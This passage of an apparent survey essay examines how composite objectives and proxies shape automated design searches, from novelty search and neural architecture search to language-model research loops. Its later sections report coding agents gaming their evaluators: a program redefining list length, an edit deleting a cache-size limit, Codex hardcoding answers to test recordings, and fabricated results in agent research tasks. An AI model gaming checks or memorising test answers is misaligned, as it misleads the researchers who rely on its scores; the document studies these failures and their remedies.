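Novelty search did significantly better than a search for the objective in both of the paper's tasks, navigating mazes and making a two-legged robot walk. In the harder maze, it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while the search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a measure of closeness to it helps a search reach it.

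This kind of novelty is harder to game than a judge's novelty score. Once many robots have reached a corner, another robot that ends up there earns little, whereas a judge without a record of earlier designs could reward the same trick every time.

But rewarding novelty is only useful if there are few ways to be novel. In a closed maze, a robot soon runs out of new places to reach except those on the way to the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places in the empty space outside, and novelty search rarely reached the exit.

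The description of behaviour therefore guides much of the search, as a fitness function normally would. Two coordinates describe a robot's final position, which happens to be what matters for leaving a maze. For a neural network architecture, it is much less clear what to compare. If a system compared the text of the code, renaming the variables would count as novelty.

Most later work combines novelty with performance. Some systems add the two in a weighted sum, and others use them as separate objectives in Pareto selection. Clune and colleagues used Pareto selection to draw their map, rewarding networks for performance and for having a combination of connection cost and modularity unlike those already found. They found high-performing networks across the map, whereas a random sample of more than two billion networks had contained none.

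MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015) divides designs into cells by properties that the researchers choose, and keeps the best performer in each cell. In a search for programs, one cell might hold programs of up to 50 lines and the next those of 51 to 100. Short programs then compete only with other short programs, so researchers don't have to decide how much performance to trade for each line saved. The empty program can't fill the population either, because it can occupy only one cell. AlphaEvolve's database of programs is based partly on this method.

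Using a judge's grade to define the cells would also limit the harm from an inflated grade. A design with an inflated grade would end up in the wrong cell, but it would survive only if it performed best there.

### A different order of tests for each parent

A performance score is usually a sum in its own right, since it adds up the results of many tests. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, avoids that sum. To choose one parent, the system

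1. puts the tests in a random order;
2. keeps only the programs with the best result on the first test;
3. keeps only the best of those on the next test, and so on, until one program is left or the tests run out, in which case it picks one of the remaining programs at random.

For the next parent, it starts again with all programs and a new order. Consider three programs and their errors on four tests:

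| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

C clearly has the lowest summed error, but lexicase selection never chooses it, because A wins whenever test 1 or 2 comes first and B wins otherwise. Passing over C makes sense if the task is to write a correct program. C is slightly wrong on every test, while A and B each contain code that fully solves half of the problem, and a child might combine the two.

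In 2015, Thomas Helmuth and Spector compared selection methods on 29 exercises from introductory programming courses. Lexicase selection solved more of the exercises than tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and picks the one with the lowest summed error. Lexicase selection also tended to solve them in a larger share of runs. The results are less relevant where a compromise is acceptable, because lexicase selection neglects programs like C.

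If performance and quality were the only two criteria, each would come first in half of the selections, so half of the parents would be whatever designs had the top quality grade. With 100 tests and one quality grade, the grade would come first in about 1% of selections. It could also decide between programs that tied on every test before it, but a design with an inflated grade and poor test results would rarely become a parent.

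### Software metrics as targets

Software engineers have many metrics for the quality of a program's structure. *Metrics Are Fitness Functions Too* (Harman and Clark, 2004) proposed using them to guide automated searches. One application is refactoring, which means changing how code is organised without changing what it does. A search can apply thousands of small refactorings and keep those that improve the metric. Since the program should behave as before, the result depends almost entirely on the quality metric rather than on performance.

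Refactoring can also be used to test the metrics themselves. If two metrics measure the same quality, a refactoring that improves one should usually improve the other. In *Experimental assessment of software metrics using automated refactoring* (2012), Ó Cinnéide, Tratt and colleagues tested this for cohesion, the degree to which the parts of a class (a unit of code that groups data with the methods that use it) belong together. They applied more than 3,000 refactorings to eight Java programs with over 300,000 lines in total, and calculated five cohesion metrics before and after each one. The metrics disagreed in 55% of cases.

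For example, suppose a class has three methods and four variables. In one version, two methods use all four variables and the third uses none. In another, all three methods share one variable, and each also uses one that the others don't.

| Cohesion metric | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of method pairs with any variable in common | 33% | 100% |
| Average share of the variables that a pair has in common | 33% | 25% |

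Both metrics are reasonable ways to measure "belonging together", but they rank the two versions in opposite orders, so a search would produce different code depending on which one it used.

Harman, Clark and Ó Cinnéide (2013) describe such conflicts as startling and see searches as a good way to find them. However, we can't tell from a disagreement which metric is wrong.

In 2015, Simons, Singer and White surveyed professional software engineers about the quality of example code and compared the answers with metrics that refactoring searches commonly use. They found little or no correlation. The engineers' comments suggested that quality depends on things that can't be seen in the code's structure, including how the software behaves when it runs. The researchers recommended giving the search information about that behaviour and possibly keeping a person involved.

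Engineers' opinions are also a proxy, and METR's maintainers were not very consistent in their code reviews. But random inconsistency would only weaken a correlation, and the engineers gave reasons for disagreeing with the metrics.

Cohesion metrics are as exact as the connection cost and take only slightly more computation. A refactoring tool also can't improve their values without changing the code accordingly. So these properties aren't enough to make a component safe. They protect against measurement errors, but code with better cohesion values isn't necessarily easier for engineers to understand and change, which is what they want.

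Clune and colleagues tested that step for the connection cost by giving their networks a new task. A similar test for cohesion would have engineers or a coding agent add the same new feature to the original and refactored code, and compare their time and mistakes on each version.

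## Accuracy combined with cost in automated machine learning

Engineers can disagree about whether code is cohesive, but they can measure how long a phone takes to run a neural network. Running time, memory and size are therefore the usual second criteria, after accuracy, in neural architecture search, the branch of automated machine learning that looks for better network designs. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced the term "neural architecture search" for a method in which one neural network designs others and learns from how well they perform. Later searches propose designs using evolution, gradient descent or a language model.

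### An exchange rate between accuracy and latency

The field's best-known composite objective comes from *MnasNet* (2018), a Google search for image classifiers that run on phones. Latency here is the time a phone needs to process one image:

score = accuracy × (latency / target)^w

A negative w makes slower designs score lower. To choose its value, the team started from an observation: doubling a network's latency usually brought about 5% more accuracy in relative terms, for example from 70% to 73.5%. A network and a version of it that is twice as slow and 5% more accurate should then score the same:

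1.05 × 2^w = 1, so w = −log(1.05)/log(2) ≈ −0.07

This exponent describes the trade-offs that network designs typically offer, which may differ from the trade-offs a user would accept. The team intended this, because a formula roughly neutral between fast and slow designs lets one search return good designs at several speeds.

The search sampled about 8,000 designs, trained each for five epochs (passes through the training images) and timed each on a Pixel 1 phone. The team then fully trained the best 15. In the table, the MobileNets were designed by people, and NASNet-A comes from an earlier search that ignored latency. The scores are calculated from the formula using the team's latency target of 75 milliseconds.

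| Network | Operations per image | Latency | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 575 million | 113 ms | 70.6% | 0.686 |
| NASNet-A | 564 million | 183 ms | 74.0% | 0.695 |
| MobileNetV2 | 300 million | 75 ms | 72.0% | 0.720 |
| MnasNet-A1 | 312 million | 78 ms | 75.2% | 0.750 |
| MnasNet-A3 | 403 million | 103 ms | 76.7% | 0.750 |

The two MnasNet designs tie although one is a third slower, which is what the exponent was meant to achieve.

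Part of their lead over MobileNetV2 came from better training. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, retrained several of these networks with the same settings. MobileNetV2's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.3%, while MnasNet-B1, a simpler relative of the designs above, stayed at 74.5%. This cut the gap from 2.5 points to 1.2.

### Why TuNAS penalised fast designs too

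Bender and colleagues also built a search system, TuNAS, for products that need a network with a particular latency. The MnasNet formula is awkward for this because it is a product, so changing the target latency scales every score equally and doesn't change the ranking. The winning network's latency depends on w and the available designs, so the researchers had to try seven values of w, from −0.03 to −0.09, to get reliably close to their target. They had to tune w again whenever they changed the search space, and in practice their experiments took seven times as much computation.

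*MnasNet* also describes a harder version, which penalises only designs slower than the target. In the TuNAS experiments, a strong penalty produced latencies near 75 ms when the target was about 85 ms, although this version should favour the most accurate design within the limit. The search samples each design choice from learned probabilities, so if the typical sample were exactly at the target, many samples would exceed it. The search therefore settled on faster designs.

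TuNAS therefore penalises any distance from the target, in either direction:

score = accuracy − b × |latency/target − 1|

Larger networks are usually more accurate, so the best design within a latency limit should be close to that limit. With a target of 84 ms, five searches with this formula averaged 84.1 ± 0.4 ms and 75.0% accuracy, while the MnasNet formula gave 79.5 ± 3.3 ms and 74.8%. This formula gave better control over latency and required fewer searches, but its designs were about as good for their speed as those found with the MnasNet formula.

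The drawback is that the formula can give a higher score to a design that is both slower and less accurate. If b is 0.1, a network with 75% accuracy at 42 ms scores 0.70, and one with 72% at 84 ms scores 0.72. This will rarely happen when a search only rearranges familiar building blocks. It would be a serious flaw in a search for new mechanisms, where the best possible result is a network that is both faster and more accurate.

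### Operation counts and running time

Many earlier searches counted a network's arithmetic operations instead of timing it, because counting doesn't require running the network on a phone. NASNet-A uses slightly fewer operations than MobileNetV1 but takes 62% longer to run. The count omits the time a processor spends moving data and starting many small steps, so a search can lower the count without making the network faster.

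The number of operations predicts running time well among networks of similar design. MobileNetV2, its enlarged version and the three MnasNet designs all take about 25 ms per 100 million operations. NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A, two products of automated search, take 32 and 34 ms for the same number. The relationship therefore no longer holds when the network's structure changes, as it does during an architecture search.

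In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had coding agents modify the program that trains a small language model in Karpathy's autoresearch. The agents tried to reduce one of nine measures of resource use, such as memory or training time, while keeping the model's prediction error below a limit. One search cut the number of operations per training token by 72%, but the time to generate text fell by only 6%, from 552 to 520 ms. A second search started from the resulting program, targeted generation time, and reduced it to 65 ms without changing the operation count.

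The two quantities belong to different phases, training and use, so there is no reason to expect them to fall in proportion. But a search that measured speed by the count would not have rewarded the second improvement, which was far larger.

TuNAS is a useful intermediate case because its latencies were simulated. MnasNet-B1 was about 7 ms slower than MobileNetV2 in the simulation but 2 ms slower in the MnasNet team's phone measurements, though the test conditions may have differed. Bender and colleagues also report the final latencies from simulation, so the close match to 84 ms shows that TuNAS could control simulated latency, but not how fast the networks would run on a phone.

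### DARTS and the skip connection

Accuracy is usually the component that takes more computation to measure, because it requires training. DARTS, a method from 2018, avoids training each candidate separately. It builds one large network that contains every candidate operation at every position and mixes their outputs, each with an adjustable strength. Gradient descent tunes the strengths to reduce the error on validation data (examples set aside for comparing designs). At the end, DARTS keeps only the strongest operations.

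One candidate operation is the skip connection, which passes its input unchanged. Learning signals travel through it easily, which helps the large network train, so its strength grows. But a final network made mostly of skip connections has little that can learn. In *DARTS-* (2020), Chu, Wang and colleagues showed that skip connections can become dominant even when they start at a disadvantage, and they suspect that this causes the poor final networks. In *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021), a search with a deeper network chose skip connections for as many as 16 of 16 operations. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) ran DARTS five times and found that test error rose with the share of skip connections.

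*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) found that failed designs tended to come from searches in which the validation error had become very sensitive to the strengths of the candidate operations. Keeping one operation and deleting its rivals changes these strengths drastically, so when sensitivity is high, the error measured before the deletion poorly predicts the error of the remaining network. The paper recommends stopping the search when this sensitivity grows, or regularising the training more strongly.

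Other remedies act on the skip connections themselves. According to *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023), a survey of these methods, P-DARTS randomly disables them early in the search and gradually stops doing so. Chu and colleagues add a separate skip connection that is always present, so that the candidate skip connection is not favored just for helping the large network train. I find this fix the most convincing because it corrects the comparison between operations instead of handicapping skip connections.

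Adding a penalty on size or latency would have made matters worse, because it also favours skip connections, which have no parameters and take almost no time. The designs that exploited the performance estimate were also the simplest, smallest and fastest available, so a quality score based on these properties would have rewarded the gaming it was meant to catch.

Differentiable search is in use again for language models. *DASH* (2026) uses it to choose the type of attention for each layer, in about 20 minutes on a single GPU. It freezes all the weights and tunes only the strengths, so the operations can't adapt to one another during the search, which may avoid part of the old problem. It then trains the chosen design to imitate the original model and evaluates the result, which should at least reveal a bad choice.

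### Scores for untrained networks

Zero-cost proxies score a network without training it. They use its random starting weights and usually need only a single small batch of data and about five seconds. Some measure how learning signals would flow through the network, and others measure how differently it responds to different inputs.

These proxies have not reliably beaten a much simpler one, the number of parameters. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) compared 13 of them across 28 combinations of search space and task, after several papers had found simple counts competitive in most settings. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) reports that little has changed. One popular proxy, Synflow, is essentially a smooth parameter counter. Another, ZiCo, was presented as the first to beat parameter count consistently, but it lost that advantage when the candidates differed mainly in size. No single proxy robustly beats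 parameter or operation counts both in search spaces where designs differ in structure and in those where they differ in size.

According to *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023), however, several proxies beat both counts among the most accurate 5% of designs on some benchmarks, and many work well within one family, such as MobileNets. Both exceptions matter in practice because a search mostly has to choose among good, similar designs.

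Combining proxies helps if they capture different properties. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* found that its proxies carried substantial complementary information, and *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of about 1,000 papers, describes proxies as weak learners that can improve results when combined with each other or with other methods. But *ZAPS* (2026) warns that combining them naively duplicates information and amplifies shared noise. On one standard benchmark, the number of operations and the number of parameters have a correlation of 0.996, so a sum that includes both counts size twice.

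A composite score with a size penalty can also fail when its proxy for accuracy mostly tracks size. Suppose the proxy is roughly a × size and the penalty is c × size. The total is then roughly (a − c) × size, so the search favors the largest network allowed if a is greater than c, and the smallest if a is less than c. Two networks of the same size get about the same score, even if one is a better design.

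LiteTransformerSearch, as *Evolutionary Computation in the Era of Large Language Model* (2024) describes it, avoids this by explicitly using the number of parameters in a language model's decoder layers as a proxy for accuracy and measuring hardware costs separately on the target device. It therefore looks for designs that have many parameters but run quickly. This is sensible when the candidates are all ordinary transformers, but the score would not reward a new mechanism for using the same number of parameters better.

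### How far to trust a short training run

Many searches led by language models train each candidate briefly. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026), for example, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy after one epoch. Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search*, give a formula for how reliable such a ranking is. The signal is the variance of fully trained accuracy across designs, and the noise is the variance of the gap between full and short training. If accuracy and gap are independent and follow bell curves, the correlation between short and full results is

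ρ = 1/√(1 + noise/signal)

and the correlation between the two rankings is (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of two points. Early in a search, when designs differ in accuracy by a standard deviation of six points, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.94. Once the surviving designs differ by a standard deviation of only one point, the correlation falls to 0.43. At that stage, training for one epoch is still enough to identify failures, but it is a poor way to choose the best design.

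Adhikari and colleagues checked the formula on designs written by three language models, training each design for 50 epochs. The predictions below come from their formula and measured ratios.

| Language model | Designs | Signal/noise | Predicted rank correlation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16 | 0.330 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Qwen | 15 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 12 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

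The formula's estimates were too pessimistic every time. Adhikari and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to a ceiling effect, because many of those networks reached about 99% accuracy. The Mistral result is weaker support for one-epoch tests than it appears, because those designs had trained on three different datasets, of handwritten digits, faces and house numbers. One epoch is enough to reveal whether one dataset is easier than another, so a high correlation needn't mean that the test can choose between two designs for the same task. For DeepSeek, whose designs all used the digits, the correlation was not statistically significant.

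The formula also treats the gap as random, but a short run may consistently favour designs that learn quickly at first. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, one search started from a network with attention, and the best design it found had none. The paper takes this as a sign that the method can drop parts that don't suit the task. But attention often needs more training than convolutions to perform well, so a one-epoch test could have produced the same result on a task where attention would eventually help.

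To test the effect of longer training, Chen and colleagues took six programs that agents had found using ten-minute runs and retrained them for an hour. After half an hour, the programs had needed 28% to 43% less time, data or updates than the original program to reach the same quality. After an hour, all six had higher errors than the original program, at 0.937 to 0.977 bits per byte against 0.930. In at least two, the learning-rate schedule had almost or entirely stopped the learning by minute 27.

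The agents' task was to reach a fixed quality using few resources, and this isn't a failure at that task. The ideas were also worth keeping, because a new search that could combine and adapt them, with an hour of training for each test, reached 0.911 with a model of the original size.

### Testing survivors at larger sizes

A small network can mislead, as a short run can, so several systems, including ASI-ARCH, test promising designs again at a larger size. Genesys, which Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) present in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, uses what they call a ladder of scales. It tests language model designs at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters and trains fewer designs at each larger size. It produced 1,162 new designs and trained 1,062 of them. The best were competitive with known architectures, beating comparable ones such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine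 common benchmarks.

In Genesys, a design's fitness is its average performance across tasks and model sizes. Averaging makes it harder for a design to succeed because of a quirk at one size, but a result at 14 million parameters counts as much as one at 350 million, even though the larger model is closer to what people would use. Code quality is not part of the average. A checker separately tests whether a design is numerically stable and efficient, whether gradients can flow through it, and whether it prevents predictions from using later words.

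In *Composer*, Acun, Sinha and colleagues (2026) searched for the best order of attention and feed-forward layers. They report lower loss than Meta's Llama 3.2 architecture at sizes from 350 million to 8 billion parameters, and accuracy about two points higher on average. Their search used models of a few million parameters, and its results depended heavily on the test data. When they shrank the model and the web text together, the resulting design only slightly beat Llama 3.2, and its advantage faded with more training. Artificial puzzles that required manipulating sequences of symbols worked better, perhaps because small models can learn them.

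Acun and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.97 between the small tests and results at 1 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it appears to rest on only five designs, ranging from the worst in the search to the best. Two of the five used only one kind of layer, and almost any test would rank those two last. The top design from the small tests did worse at 1 billion parameters than a design built from the most common choice at each layer among the leading candidates. Acun and colleagues think that choosing this way smooths out noise and overfitting.

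The reported training budgets were also small for the largest models. The largest budget, 4 × 10²⁰ operations, would be enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 8 billion tokens, or roughly one token per parameter. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, had language-model agents run a similar search. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents tested million-parameter models for 24 hours, and the researchers enlarged the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. At 1 billion parameters, the 14 resulting architectures consistently beat both Llama 3.2 and Composer's designs. Two of them improved accuracy over Llama 3.2 by 2.4% and 3.8%. In the companion project, AIRA-Design, agents wrote new attention mechanisms that came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results on two tests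 with long inputs.

In the paper, a design from AIRA-Compose "scales" 54% faster than Llama 3.2 and 71% faster than Composer's best transformer. If both figures refer to the same measure, Composer's design improves about 10% more slowly with scale than Llama 3.2 does, so its advantage might shrink in larger models. Three researchers worked on both projects, so the comparison is probably fair to Composer.

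The most careful procedure so far is *ArchSpace*, a public standard from November 2026. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask contributors to train a new architecture and a baseline at five compute budgets, the largest 100 times the smallest, and to fit a curve that predicts loss from compute. Contributors then train models with 1 billion parameters on about 160 billion tokens. They compare models only at the end of each training stage, because the ranking can reverse while the learning rate is falling.

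The fitted laws differ from the measured losses by about 0.25% on average. Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet by only 0.16% in ASI-ARCH's small tests, so the laws alone may not be accurate enough to rank architectures this close in loss, though errors that affect both equally would cancel.

### Overfitting the validation score

Repeatedly choosing the design with the best validation score can also overfit that score, even when each design is fully trained at its final size. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed a large collection of benchmark results on tuning hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. They found this overfitting more common than researchers had assumed, usually mild but occasionally severe. According to *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), the problem may appear only after a search has tried many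 settings, and there is no agreed solution, although one proposal is to divide the data differently for each evaluation.

Coding agents seem to have the same problem. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AIRA₂* that the overfitting reported in earlier work came from noisy evaluation rather than from solutions memorising the data. If so, a steadier evaluation should help more than a shorter search. On a set of machine-learning competitions, their agents kept improving, from an average percentile of 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72 hours.

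### Do measured costs hold up better than estimated ones?

In these cases, searches that measured a cost directly mostly reduced it. Timing designs on a phone led to networks that ran fast on that phone, and targeting generation time made a program eight times faster after a search on operation counts had barely helped. Most of the serious failures came from estimates of accuracy, such as the operation strengths in DARTS or the scores of untrained networks.

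But a metric needs more than exactness, as the cohesion metrics showed. Operation and parameter counts fail as proxies for speed or accuracy, though a parameter count works well when the goal is a model that fits in a small memory. Latency and memory use are safer targets because they affect users directly, so a search can improve the measurement only by reducing the actual delay or memory use. Even then, latency on one phone is only a proxy for latency on another.

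Recent searches led by language models often limit resource use instead of subtracting a penalty for it from the score. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* caps networks at 300 million operations and 2 million parameters. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) gives its agent a parameter budget and device limits as hard constraints, and suggests removing parts as one way to improve a design. Chen and colleagues instead limit the error and minimise resource use.

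Their results show that a search uses up almost everything a limit allows. When the error had to stay below 1.02, 1.05 or 2.0 bits per byte, one method's smallest models had errors of 1.0195, 1.0497 and 1.9963. The last of these models had 0.7 million parameters, compared with 50 million in the original program, but its predictions were far worse. Model size was measured correctly in all three cases, but whether the result was useful depended on the error limit.

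A search that reduces the use of one measured resource can also increase the use of others that are not measured. One search reduced the memory that a model needs for each active request from about 33,800 kibibytes to 1 kibibyte. That is room for about 500 two-byte numbers, so the program must recompute or do without nearly everything a normal model stores. The search also limited latency. Without that limit, a program could have reached the same memory figure while being too slow to be useful. In another experiment, a search for shorter training time began with a program that an earlier search had made as small as possible. Training time fell by 21%, but the number of parameters, which was no longer the target, rose by 25%.

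## How language-model research loops exploit their evaluators

Adding metrics to a search may help even when researchers care about only one of them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), who introduced AlphaEvolve, report that optimising several metrics "often improves results for the single target metric". Their tentative explanation is that programs that do well on different metrics tend to work differently, and AlphaEvolve shows the language model earlier programs as examples, so more varied examples may lead to more varied proposals.

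No experiment in the paper tests this claim. The team removed five parts of the system one at a time, including the reuse of earlier programs and the stronger language model, and results got worse each time. But it didn't compare runs scored on several metrics with runs scored on one, so the claim rests on the team's experience.

The paper's search for faster ways to multiply matrices shows how a second metric could help. The main score is the number of multiplications a method needs. The evaluator also records how often a program reaches its best number from different random starting points. Suppose two programs reach 49 multiplications, one in 5% of attempts and the other in 40%. Their main scores are the same, but the second program is probably the better parent.

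Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, recommends extra metrics of this kind but warns that a badly weighted one causes reward hacking. For a program that plays matches, it suggests

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible)

with w below 1. The fraction can't exceed 1, so no number of points can make up for winning one match fewer. This is strict priority written as a sum.

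Partial credit can still mislead a search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a mathematician who used AlphaEvolve to look for the fewest planes that cut every edge of a geometric figure. The search made little progress because the score rarely changed, so the support team suggested allowing missed edges at a high penalty. However, the mathematician had pointed out that solutions cutting 99% of the edges can look very different from those that cut them all.

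Users can also keep the metrics separate. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, the database then keeps the best program on each metric and draws parents from across the metrics. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* warns, without giving figures, that passing five benchmark scores separately can lead to overfitting on some of them, whereas passing only their sum generalised better to unseen benchmarks. It also advises against using more than three to five metrics, and the scoring guide suggests starting with one because a single score is easier to debug.

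AlphaEvolve can also assess architectural quality by having a separate language model grade a property such as simplicity. It then uses the grade as another score or as a threshold for discarding programs. The paper's experiments don't test this option either. If the grade is kept as a separate metric, a poor program could survive because of an undeservedly high grade, as it could under Pareto selection.

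One of the most successful programs in Novikov and colleagues' paper is a formula of a few lines that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The team chose to search for code rather than train a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug code. The program can only rank machines that the existing scheduler has found suitable, so it can't gain by breaking the scheduler's rules. The team also tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measured the savings in operation.

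### Missing rules in the evaluator

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) cites an audit that found fabricated or invalid results in 8 of 10 research tasks carried out by coding agents. Most of the failures that researchers described in 2025 and 2026 fall into three groups: evaluators that lacked a rule, programs that fitted the particular examples in the test, and agents that could reach the code or data that determined their score.

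*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* is a study of 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. It describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. In one case, a program created a new type of list with its own definition of length. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but an evaluator that measures the length of such a list runs code from the program it is grading. Converting the output to an ordinary list before measuring it would prevent this.

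The interface includes an agent that looks for known loopholes before a search starts. The agent was good at finding the common ones, but others often appeared during the search. The study gives no counts for either kind. The mathematicians often ran a short search, checked which loopholes it had exploited, corrected the setup and started again.

A missing rule also affected the search in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A language model processing a long text stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. The search used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to find programs that decide which tokens to keep. The fitness function combined two scores from RULER, a benchmark of tasks such as finding facts in long texts, with weights of 0.25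 and 0.75.

One edit deleted the code that limited how many tokens a program could keep. The program then kept the whole cache and received a high score without saving any memory. For programs that choose individual tokens, the evaluator now requires exactly the permitted number of positions, with no repeats and none outside the text. It treats any violation as invalid output, so high accuracy can't offset it.

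A simplicity component would have made this failure worse, because deleting code makes a program shorter. A penalty for memory use would have lowered the program's score, but a large enough gain in accuracy could have outweighed it. Testing on new questions wouldn't have exposed the problem, because a full cache helps with those too. The constraint works because it checks the requirement directly, much as ASI-ARCH's causality check does.

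Small errors in an evaluator can also change the problem. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) worked on the same circle-packing problem as ASI-Evolve, with 26 circles in a unit square. OpenEvolve's evaluator lets circles overlap or stick out of the square by up to 0.000001, while AlphaEvolve's allows no tolerance. ThetaEvolve's best sum of radii was 2.635983, against 2.635863 for AlphaEvolve. Shrinking all 26 radii by 0.000001 lowers the sum by only 0.000026, so the improvement didn't depend on the tolerance.

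For another problem, the evaluator published with AlphaEvolve had typos, and correcting them meant the old and new results couldn't be compared directly. New test data wouldn't have revealed the typos, but a second, independently written evaluator might have.

Wang and colleagues also added a narrow novelty requirement. A program gets a negative score if it matches an earlier one when comments are ignored. Their system trains the language model on the scores of its programs, so without this rule the model could earn a high reward by repeating the best program so far.

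A judge that reads the code might have noticed the altered list or the missing limit on the cache. It would have been more useful to inspect a program the judge flagged than to take a few points off its total score.

### Programs that fit the test examples

An evaluator can apply every rule correctly and still reward a program for memorising answers. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening during the development of an app that checks how well people have memorised the Quran. The program receives an error-prone speech transcript, identifies the verses and splits the transcript between them. Its score, where lower is better, is the sum of three errors, for identifying verses, splitting the text and rejecting recordings that aren't recitation.

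The team gave the task to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent had three runs that followed Karpathy's autoresearch pattern, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Lines of code | 202 to 341 | 387 to 486 |
| Verse numbers written into the code | 0 | 19 to 41 |

All six programs used the same general method, but Codex's also contained answers to individual test recordings. Two programs scored better than the answer key, which is a reason to inspect any program. The key itself scored about 0.008 because two of its labels were inconsistent.

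Both agents had instructions to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions. This had no effect on memorisation, because each memorised answer improved the score and so the rule did not apply. A penalty for length might have worked better. Codex's programs averaged 165 lines more than Claude's and scored 0.071 lower (better), so a penalty of more than about 0.00043 per line would have put Claude's average ahead. But Codex could have put all the memorised answers on one line, and the penalty would also have discouraged useful code.

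A judge with access to the code would almost certainly notice dozens of verse numbers, but its grade would still have needed enough weight to offset the 0.071. Counting the numbers automatically, as the researchers did afterwards, is a more reliable test, though an agent that knew about it could store the answers in another form.

For a second study, the researchers added a held-out test set, told both agents about it, stopped showing the correct answers in failure reports, and isolated the runs from each other. The memorisation disappeared, along with the large difference in scores. Because the researchers made all four changes together, it is unclear which of them mattered. Hiding the correct answers may have been enough, since it removed the easiest way to copy them.

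On the held-out recordings, Codex's programs identified and split verses better than Claude's, with a combined error of 0.085 against 0.121. They did worse only in failing to reject one recording that wasn't recitation. The whole dataset contains only four such recordings, so if the third error component is the share of these that a program fails to reject, one mistake adds at least 0.25, more than the other two errors combined.

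These results complicate the case for a quality grade. In the first study, a judge would have been right to prefer Claude's shorter programs to Codex's memorised answers, but might have wrongly concluded that Claude was better at the task. Askarbekuly and colleagues cite other benchmarks in which both agents hardcoded answers, so the contrast in their first study may not hold elsewhere.

A search can also fit the conditions of a test without memorising anything. Poudel and colleagues first searched for programs that removed 12% of the cache, and the score rose from 76.9 to 85.5 over four versions. The fourth version scored about 20 points below existing methods when it had to remove 25% of the cache, and about 40 points below when it had to remove 83%.

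This check held out conditions rather than questions. The researchers then restarted the search at 83% and gave the programs access to different information. The new starting program already scored about 91.2, and evolution added only 0.2, so almost all of the improvement came from redesigning the search. The resulting method still does worse than some others at understanding long documents, and searching on RULER alone didn't correct this.

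A search for misuse detectors had a better result on held-out data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations. AlphaEvolve optimised a weighted combination of the false-alarm rate and the missed-attack rate, and the team selected two of AlphaEvolve's designs for further comparison.

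The final test shared no prompts with the training or validation data, and it included new kinds of prompts, such as long texts and known jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). It also weighted errors differently, because the team had run AlphaEvolve before settling on its final measure. One of the discovered probes still beat the baseline designs, with an estimated probability above 95% that the improvement was real. The composite contained only measures of accuracy, so this success provides little evidence about architectural quality.

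### The gap between score and quality in longer searches

Akhbari calls the difference between a candidate's score and its true quality the proxy-quality gap, and argues that it may widen as a search ranks more candidates. In an evolutionary search, the total number of candidates across all generations matters, so spreading the same total over more generations doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. Akhbari doesn't measure this effect, but Hu and Tang's experiments with small test samples showed the part of it that comes from luck.

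Some suggestive evidence comes from Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*. Nine language models each tried to improve a harness, which is the program that gives another language model its tools and instructions. A model could evaluate up to 20 versions on 160 tasks. The researchers then tested the version it submitted on 448 other tasks. They describe three of the lower-scoring runs in detail:

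| Model improving the harness | Best score during search | Submitted version, search tasks | Submitted version, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 45.9 | 45.9 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.7 | 45.4 | 39.4 |
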